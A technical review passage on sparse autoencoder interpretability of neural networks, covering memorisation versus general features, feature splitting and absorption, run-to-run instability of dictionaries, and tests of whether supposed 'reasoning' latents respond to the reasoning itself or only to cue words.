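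The features the network learns from large datasets are also general only in a fairly limited sense. In the synthetic data, "ferry" is always the same coordinate and varies only in strength. The network has to separate it from whatever else is in the example, but never has to find what a car ferry shares with a rowing boat, let alone with a tunnel. The experiment shows how a network can move from storing combinations to storing their parts, but not how it could form a concept whose instances differ.

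There is some evidence that toy models of superposition carry over to large networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that language models agree quantitatively with a related toy model's predictions of how the loss falls as a model gains dimensions. Because these predictions are only about loss, they don't show whether any direction in a language model stores a single example.

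### Image models

In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that a similar transition occurs in a two-layer network that removes noise from images. If the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are distinct enough, its weights can become scaled copies of the images. If it has far fewer units than images, its weights can instead capture the main ways in which each cluster of images varies. Duplicated images can remain stored alongside this general structure, much like Jermyn's repeated example. In the experiments, the training faces were visible in the weights of a network trained on five faces, but not in those of a network trained on 10,000.

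The same researchers then examined large image generators. Memorised images activated a few units very strongly, while new images activated units more evenly. This difference alone separated memorised from new images with an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.998 on three models. SAE training also favours a few strongly active latents, so sparse activity alone does not show that a latent represents something general.

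The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a fairly sudden shift away from memorisation as datasets grow. One image generator eventually memorised datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 images, but not those of 10,000 to 50,000.

### How much text can a language model store?

A language model can complete a passage without having stored it. If a training text gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a model that can multiply will produce the same digits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore count only the information about a text that general knowledge can't supply. They estimate how many bits it takes to encode the text with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data, and how many it takes with both that model and the one under study. If the text takes 100 bits with the reference model alone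 and 60 with both, the model under study has memorised 40 bits of it.

Models with the GPT-2 architecture stored about 3.6 bits per parameter when trained on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, while one recent model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. On real text, the error on new passages rose and then fell around the point where the data exceeded the model's capacity, as in the toy experiment. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every text has to share information between texts.

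With enough data, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so general patterns could account for all the successful completions. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, whereas texts such as the US Constitution occur many times on the web. In the toy model, just five repetitions were enough to give an example its own direction.

### Separating memorised from shared structure

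In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for stored text in the weights of the language model OLMo-2 7B. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. For example, if each of 1,000 texts depends on its own weight direction, with a curvature of 50 for that text and 0 for the others, each of these directions has an average curvature of only 0.05. A direction that all the texts depend on, with a curvature of 5 for every text, has an average of 5. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove stored texts and leave shared mechanisms in place.

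The researchers estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. They tested the edited model on passages for which the original model, given 64 tokens, could produce the next 48 exactly. The success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

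Other abilities declined by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit had little effect on accuracy for common types of facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on rarer types, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%.

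Merullo and colleagues point out that a model has to memorise that Paris is the capital of France, but that this knowledge isn't tied to any one sentence. A direction for this fact could therefore be general across wordings and still concern only one city.

The separation is also far from complete. At one layer, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text. An edit that used only the weights, with no curvature estimate, worked about as well, reducing recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations. Merullo and colleagues also concede that rarely used directions could contain precise mechanisms, such as those for arithmetic, rather than memories.

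Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the curvature method on small networks, where they could calculate the curvature exactly within each layer. They added 500 pictures of random noise with random labels to a set of photographs, so a network could learn the noise labels only by memorising them. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while the network got fewer than 30% of the noise pictures right. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the photographs from the noise.

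In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. Across the network as a whole, the method separated true from false labels only when they calculated the curvature from correctly labelled photographs. This requires knowing in advance which examples the network had to memorise. They warn that the pattern may differ in larger models.

Long passages probably don't each have a single direction, unlike examples in the toy model. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that various tokens at the start of a memorised passage trigger parts of what follows, and that the model's general language ability fills the gaps. *Reason to Rote* (2025) similarly argues that language models build on general computation when they memorise incorrect labels. A latent that fires on the opening of the US Constitution could therefore be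 a trigger for the next few words, a general feature of legal language that helps to complete them, or both.

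## Why do general features break into narrower ones as dictionaries grow?

An SAE may not give a general feature a single latent, even if the model has learned that feature. In the small dictionary worked out by hand earlier, the "bridge" latent stayed at zero for a bridge in San Francisco because a narrower latent could rebuild the vector with a lower loss. Training favors narrow latents in real dictionaries for the same reason, and larger dictionaries have more room for them.

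### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place, a change called feature splitting: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar division in a dictionary with 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L".

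Splitting like this does little harm. The two latents together still cover the class, and they are easy to find because a classifier recognises the letter noticeably better with both than with only one.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use coloured shapes to explain why larger dictionaries can have narrower features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information and no longer has a latent for blue things in general.

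### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and trained a probe for each letter on the activation vectors at that word. They looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. In one dictionary, the latent for S recognised tokens starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent fired instead, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

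This "short" latent had taken over the information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took the S direction out of the latent, removing what remained of it had no significant effect.

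The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this. Let the direction for "starts with S" be (1, 0) and the direction for the word "short" be (0, 1). The word "snake" then has the vector (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1), because it always comes with its first letter. Two dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

| Dictionary | Latent | Encoder weights | Direction | Activation on "snake" | Activation on "short" |
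|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | S | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Separate | "short" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing | S | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbing | "short" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the latent's direction. The separate dictionary's penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 on "short", while the absorbing dictionary's is √2 (about 1.41), the length of (1, 1). Both have a penalty of 1 on "snake". The absorbing dictionary therefore has a lower loss if "short" occurs in the data at all. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result with a penalty that ignores the length of the direction, so in their version the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1.

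Training can also reach that solution gradually. If the S latent fires at half strength on "short" and the other latent makes up the difference, the penalty is 1.62, already lower than 2.

Unlike the example of the nine coloured shapes, absorption needs no extra latents, but the narrow property must come with the broad one. The absorbing dictionary would wrongly rebuild an input with only the narrow property, (0, 1), as (1, 1). In artificial data with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature never occurred without a broader one, the narrower feature's latent absorbed the broader feature. Absorption was only partial when the broad feature varied somewhat in strength. In one example, the broad feature's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when both features were present.

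Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces them. Allowing more active latents did not solve the problem. Dictionaries with few active latents tended to miss instances, those with many tended to activate on the wrong tokens, and none performed as well as the probes.

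The Arabic-script latent may have missed the prefix for "the" for the same reason, since another Arabic latent fired on it each time. Absorption also complicates the test of replacing a bridge with a ferry. A latent that does not fire on an island ferry could represent only bridges, or it could represent transit in a dictionary where a "ferry" latent has absorbed the transit direction. To distinguish these cases, researchers could train a probe for transit and check, as Chanin and colleagues did for S, whether the ferry latent contains the probe's direction and whether the model uses that direction. In the case of "short", the general feature was still in the model and had been split only in the dictionary.

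### Are latents the basic units?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs provide a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested mostly on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, they added latents from a larger one and measured the reconstruction error. When a latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually reduced the error, because it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. When the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually increased the error, because it duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had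 no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one that fired on "make sure". Larger dictionaries therefore add new features as well as dividing existing ones.

To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on activation vectors. It had 2,304 latents of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The parts often made sense:

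| Latent | Labels of its parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | fame, science, space, electricity, German, an initial capital E |
| Rugby | sports and sports leagues, Ireland, an initial R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

A language model given the labels of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The test was fairly easy, because the other four latents were random and even rough labels would usually rule them out. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It is trained to be sparse, like an ordinary SAE, so its own latents may not be atomic either.

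Still, many of its latents resembled those of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2, which supports the idea that large dictionaries combine broader features into narrower latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and recommend choosing one to suit the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Training the same dictionary twice

A canonical set would also have to be unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

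Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than Top-K SAEs did.

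Many of the unshared latents had poor labels, but some had very good ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The other dictionary had no close match for it, so whether a dictionary learns an interpretable latent can depend on its random initialization.

Two dictionaries can have no matching latents and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose the vectors for some group of texts all lie in a plane. One run might cover it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any vector in the plane. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match under the 0.7 rule.

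*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The directions in this unstable group varied between runs, but they spanned much the same subspace each time.

The unstable latents were also narrower in most cases. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of unstable labels and 32% of stable ones. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency. The most important features in GPT-2 may therefore be more reproducible than the counts of shared latents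 suggest. But the stable group also included latents for single words, so a stable latent isn't necessarily general.

The amount of training data affects the latents too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. Even 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction close to the reference. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

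Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data become the same as the data grow, but only if the loss has a single best set of latents and training finds it. Dictionaries trained from different random starts disagree, so it is doubtful that both conditions hold in practice.

### Sets of latents and human categories

If single latents are unreliable, the set of all latents active on a word might represent a concept better. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. If "robin" and "hawk" each activate 40 latents and share 30 of them, their similarity is 30/50 = 0.6.

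They used this measure to group words and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. They also ranked the members of each category by their similarity to its name, and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how typical each member is. The ratings came from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's, and reflect intuitions such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

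In the main tests, which used the small model Gemma 3 270M, the sets of latents did not recover human categories better than the model's ordinary vectors. In most categories, their rankings barely correlated with human typicality. The ordinary vectors reflect typicality poorly too, so the dictionary may not be the cause. The measure also ignores how strongly each latent fires. If a network represents a bird by its resemblance to a typical case, a penguin could activate the same latents as a robin, only more weakly.

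A second experiment added adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel", and others should become active for the colour. This held in artificial data if the SAE had enough latents. But in 200 series of real phrases, with up to five adjectives each, the changes in the active latents did not match people's sense of how much the concept had changed.

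If a dictionary has narrow latents for combinations such as "blue square", we would expect some latents to switch off when the adjective is added. But the adjective also changes the model's activation vector at the noun, so some of the change could come from the model. A Top-K SAE could not pass this test anyway, because each latent that becomes active has to displace another.

### Giraffes from fifty variables

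A commenter on an online forum argued that latents may be narrow because of the SAE method rather than the model. In the commenter's example, a network draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever animal these numbers describe. The later layers have no separate representation of a giraffe, but an SAE trained on them would probably have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe".

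These latents would make the network look less general than it is. A researcher who saw only the latents would conclude that the network has a long list of animals. But if someone set the fifty numbers to the right values by hand, the network could draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

If all fifty variables have orthogonal directions and are active at strength 1, fifty general latents have a total penalty of 50, whereas one giraffe latent has a penalty of √50, or about 7. A Top-K SAE with K = 32 could use only 32 of the fifty general latents at once. Useful general variables tend to apply to many inputs and combine freely, but SAE training favours latents that are rarely active.

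Another participant replied that a language model has many tasks and works on roughly one at a time. Variables for drawing animals would be inactive while it wrote Latin or computer code, so they would be sparse across its training data. A dictionary that has to cover every task also has no room for a thousand animal latents if fifty general ones would do. This is a good reason to expect some general latents, but it becomes weaker as dictionaries grow, because it depends on the dictionary being small relative to the number of tasks.

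The encoder, as well as the penalty, affects which concepts an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of encoder builds in an assumption about the shape of concepts. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, as in the set-based theory of labels. Suppose small, medium and large animals lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A single ReLU latent can fire on large animals alone, or on medium and large ones, but not on medium ones alone.

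A Top-K SAE ranks latents against each other, so it relies on concepts lying at different angles. If its encoder has no bias terms, doubling a vector doubles every latent's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the vectors for small, medium and large animals differed only in length, they would all activate the same latents. Top-K also allows the same number of active latents for every input, although some concepts seem to need more dimensions than others. Days of the week, for example, can form a circle in two dimensions.

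In experiments on artificial data and real activation vectors, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that did not fit these assumptions. They designed a new type of SAE, SpaDE, to allow for such shapes, and it found some of the concepts the others had missed. So if a dictionary has only narrow latents for some topic, the model may still have a general feature for it that the SAE cannot represent with one latent.

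### Nested and anchored dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep broad latents. They train dictionaries of several sizes together, each containing all the smaller ones, and each has to reconstruct the activation vectors using only its own latents. The smallest dictionary has few latents, so these have to be useful for many inputs.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the S latent. If this latent fires on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent, which is outside the small dictionary, has absorbed the letter, the S latent doesn't fire and the small dictionary returns (0, 0), with an error of 2. With λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the penalty by about 0.06 but increase the error by 1.

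Bart Bussmann and colleagues, who proposed this design for language models, reported less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction. Wang and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, used a similar nested loss to put latents in a fixed order and found that repeated runs agreed more. In both designs, though, the researcher's choice of sizes affects how broad the first latents are. A broad latent could therefore result from the small size of a dictionary, whether or not the model uses that latent as a unit.

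Thomas Fel and colleagues made dictionaries more stable across runs with archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary's directions to mixtures of data points. This leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ. But a mixture of examples is closer to a prototype than to Locke's general idea.

As a simpler remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activation vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its latents became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that unstable directions can also help with reconstruction.

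### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most optimistic account so far in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is the sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that these features occur in many combinations and at many relative strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least 2K active ones for some inputs.

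Nine latents can describe the coloured shapes with one active at a time, but only if blue and square always have the same relative strength. A latent with the direction (1, 1) can rebuild a fully blue square exactly, but not a slightly blue one at (0.2, 1). Absorption has the same weakness. If "starts with S" has strength 1 and "short" has strength 2, the absorbing "short" latent adds 2 to both. The S latent would then have to fire at −1 to bring "starts with S" back to 1, which ReLU doesn't allow.

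The theory also predicts that a dictionary too small for the whole list will contain the most common features, and that larger dictionaries will keep them and add rarer ones. This prediction holds only if the number of active latents is right. In the theory, an SAE can use up to K latents without penalty, whereas an L1 penalty always favors using fewer.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, again using a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the threshold. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. The share was at most 15% with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

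The theory also predicts that broad latents lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. One example concerned texts starting with the letter *a*. The table gives the share of texts with each two-letter beginning on which a latent fired:

| Dictionary size and latent | *ah* | *ab* | *ap* | *as* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, *a* | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048, *a* | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
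| 2,048, *ab* | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048, *ap* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048, *as* | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

In the larger of these two dictionaries, the *a* latent missed most texts for which a narrower latent existed. The narrower latents' directions contained part of the *a* direction, as one would expect from absorption. At the largest sizes, a general latent for *a* returned. The biggest dictionary for one of the models also contained many latents arranged from broad to narrow, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane".

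But the researchers had also raised K, the number of latents that can be active at once, from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When they used 128 in the small dictionaries too, the *a* latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. Splitting may therefore depend more on K than on dictionary size, in which case features do not have to become narrower as dictionaries grow.

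The right K is harder to determine, because nobody knows how many features a real activation vector contains. Chanin and colleagues could not eliminate absorption by changing the number of active latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that raising K made repeated runs agree less. Both groups studied activation vectors inside language models, where each token has its own vector, so the results from embedding models may not apply to them.

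Splitting doesn't always destroy a general concept. In one of the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found a latent that fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers, and a question about the robots in the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. The earlier latent was broader, but its instances mostly just shared a word.

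## Do features respond to a concept or to the words that accompany it?

A latent that fires on both electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films clearly depends on the word. This dependence is harder to notice when a concept nearly always appears with the same words. For example, when a language model reasons step by step, its text is full of phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "first, I need to". A latent that fires on such text could represent reasoning or only the phrases, and the passages that activate it most strongly would look much the same in either case.

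### Latents for reasoning

Several groups have used SAEs to look for latents behind a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before its answer. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, noticed that models such as DeepSeek-R1 consistently use words that people associate with reasoning. They hypothesised that these words correspond to specific moments of reasoning inside the model, and looked for latents that activate selectively on them. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) reports that writing out a chain of thought makes a model's features sparser and more causally effective, but only in large enough models. Other groups compared activations on chains of thought with those on direct answers, and found that amplifying the latents that differed most made models reason at greater length.

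Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that a chain of thought differs from a direct answer in wording and style as well as in reasoning. A large difference in activation doesn't show which of these a latent tracks. They therefore set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- Reasoning specificity requires it to activate reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
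- Non-spurious correlation requires it to stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Semantic invariance requires its activation to stay roughly the same when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing its logic.

Ma and colleagues test all three on passages that the model reads. A model can read a worked solution without reasoning much itself, and it may have to reason to predict the next word of a recipe. The tests therefore show whether a latent detects reasoning in a text, which is not quite the same as taking part in the model's own reasoning.

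### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written reasoning, one on difficult mathematics problems and one on general questions. For comparison, they took 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, a large and varied collection. They cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text.

They ranked the latents by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If a latent's activation averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then *d* is 0.8, conventionally considered a large effect. They took the 100 latents with the highest *d* as candidates. The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, using two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Three more models and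 two other ways of ranking latents brought the total to 22 configurations.

Many candidates met the first criterion only loosely. Their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments. These are medium to large effects by convention, but modest for latents that are supposed to represent reasoning. When Ma and colleagues instead ranked latents in one layer of Gemma 3 4B by AUC, the top 100 averaged only 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5.

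The candidates also depended heavily on the kind of reasoning. In six layers of the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 latents. A latent for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues tested whether each candidate feature's correlation with reasoning was spurious by inserting words into ordinary text, which they call token injection. For each candidate, they found the tokens and short sequences with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary passages and compared the activations with those on 500 ordinary passages without insertions. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, replacing random words, or inserting one sequence of three tokens. For each candidate, they used the result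 from the method with the largest effect.

An effect of at least 0.8 made a latent "token-driven", 0.5 to 0.8 "partially token-driven", and 0.2 to 0.5 "weakly token-driven". They called the rest "context-dependent". The table gives some of the results, in percent of candidates:

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
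| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | general | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 |

Across the 14 main configurations, 45 to 90% of the candidate features responded at least weakly to the inserted words, and 23 to 66% showed a large effect. In the two older Gemma 2 models, at most 8% showed a large effect, and the share responding at least weakly was as low as 43%.

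Choosing the best of eight methods makes an effect easier to find, but chance explains little of this result. With 500 passages in each group, a *d* of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. The weak effects are harder to interpret because a latent that mostly tracks reasoning might also respond slightly to "therefore" and so count as weakly token-driven.

Comparing the inserted words with real reasoning is more informative. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the insertions had an average effect of 1.41, while the difference between mathematical reasoning and ordinary text was 0.89. A few inserted words thus affected these latents more than reasoning did, presumably because many 64-token stretches of reasoning contain none of a latent's strongest triggers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 of real reasoning. But the median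 rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning, so a few very active latents may account for most of the match in the averages.

### Searching for counterexamples

A few words did not activate the context-dependent latents, so these latents could still represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that activated each latent most strongly and asked it what pattern the latent might detect. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is a text without reasoning that activates the latent at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that keeps the reasoning but activates the latent at less than 5% of that maximum.

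Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid ones of each. It then judged whether the latent was a genuine reasoning feature. Of the 364 context-dependent latents in the main experiments, the researchers tested 248, with at most 20 per configuration. Gemini judged none of them genuine, and it was highly confident about 236.

One of these latents, number 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, activated strongly on passages about sharing cookies and counting stamps. It also fired on "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." In another passage that strongly activated it, Olivia has seven marbles and finds two more. Gemini's paraphrase of that passage began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and then added two to get nine. The latent hardly responded to the paraphrase, although the calculation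 was the same.

Gemini labeled the latent as a detector of the phrase "First, I need to" that fires on the word "I". But the model processes text from left to right, so the latent's activation at "I" can't depend on the later words "need to". The label is therefore probably too specific, and an "I" near the start of a sentence like this may be enough to activate the latent. This doesn't make the latent a better candidate for a reasoning feature, but it shows that finding the correct label can be hard even after another has been ruled out.

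Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. One false positive describes someone working out whether their tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and checking which tyre looks low. This is simple practical reasoning, but Ma and colleagues classify it as non-reasoning. In one false negative, the original passage is a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, while the paraphrase contains only the claim that the greatest risks arise when developers collect data. The latent may have stopped firing because the paraphrase removed the planning. Other cases, such as wiping a table or adding the marbles, don't have this problem.

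The search also doesn't measure how often a latent is wrong on natural text. Gemini can write up to 50 texts of each kind and needs only three that work, so a latent could be right nearly all the time and still fail. Ma and colleagues don't report testing the procedure on a latent whose meaning was already known, so it is unclear how often it would accept a genuine feature. The result for the 248 latents is strong evidence against calling them "reasoning" latents without qualification, but weaker evidence that they respond only to wording.

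### Turning the latents up

In a small supplementary experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the three latents that best separated mathematical reasoning from ordinary text. They added each latent's direction at twice its maximum activation and measured accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, a 30-problem edition of the AIME mathematics competition and the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA.

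| Latent turned up | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, but two of the three latents clearly reduced accuracy on GPQA. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so results of 13.6% and 20.2% suggest that the intervention disrupted the model's answers in general. A gentler intervention might have had a different effect. No latent improved accuracy, but the model may still use these latents, and Ma and colleagues do not consider steering a reliable test. Amplifying a latent for "wait" could make a model write the word more often and then check its work, even if the latent represented only the word.

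### Why sparsity favours the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect latents for cues. They suppose that an activation vector for written reasoning has the form

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is the same in all reasoning texts. The vector g is everything that varies from one text to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spread evenly over *n* other directions. Its average squared length is 1, so each of its coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

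They also suppose that the dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each of these directions, all at right angles. It could therefore rebuild every vector exactly if there were no penalty. With an L1 penalty, one can choose each latent's activation *z* separately, by minimising

(x − z)² + λ|z|

where *x* is the vector's true coordinate along that latent's direction. If *z* is positive, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If *x* lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, the best choice is zero. The penalty therefore shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and removes the ones smaller than that.

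Let *a* and *b* both be 1 and let λ be 0.5, half the scale of the varied part. The penalty then subtracts 0.25 from the cue and leaves 0.75, whatever *n* is. The coordinates of the varied part become smaller as *n* grows, so more and more of them fall below 0.25. If *u* is that threshold in standard deviations, here √n/4, the theorem states that the SAE recovers on average at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u

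of the varied part's squared length. An intermediate step in the proof also gives the exact average, which is lower still:

| Dimensions of the varied part | Standard deviation of each coordinate | *u* | Upper bound | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

By the same measure, the SAE keeps 0.75², or 56%, of the cue. A comparison of reasoning with ordinary text would then find almost only the cue's latent, even without absorption and even though the dictionary has a direction for everything.

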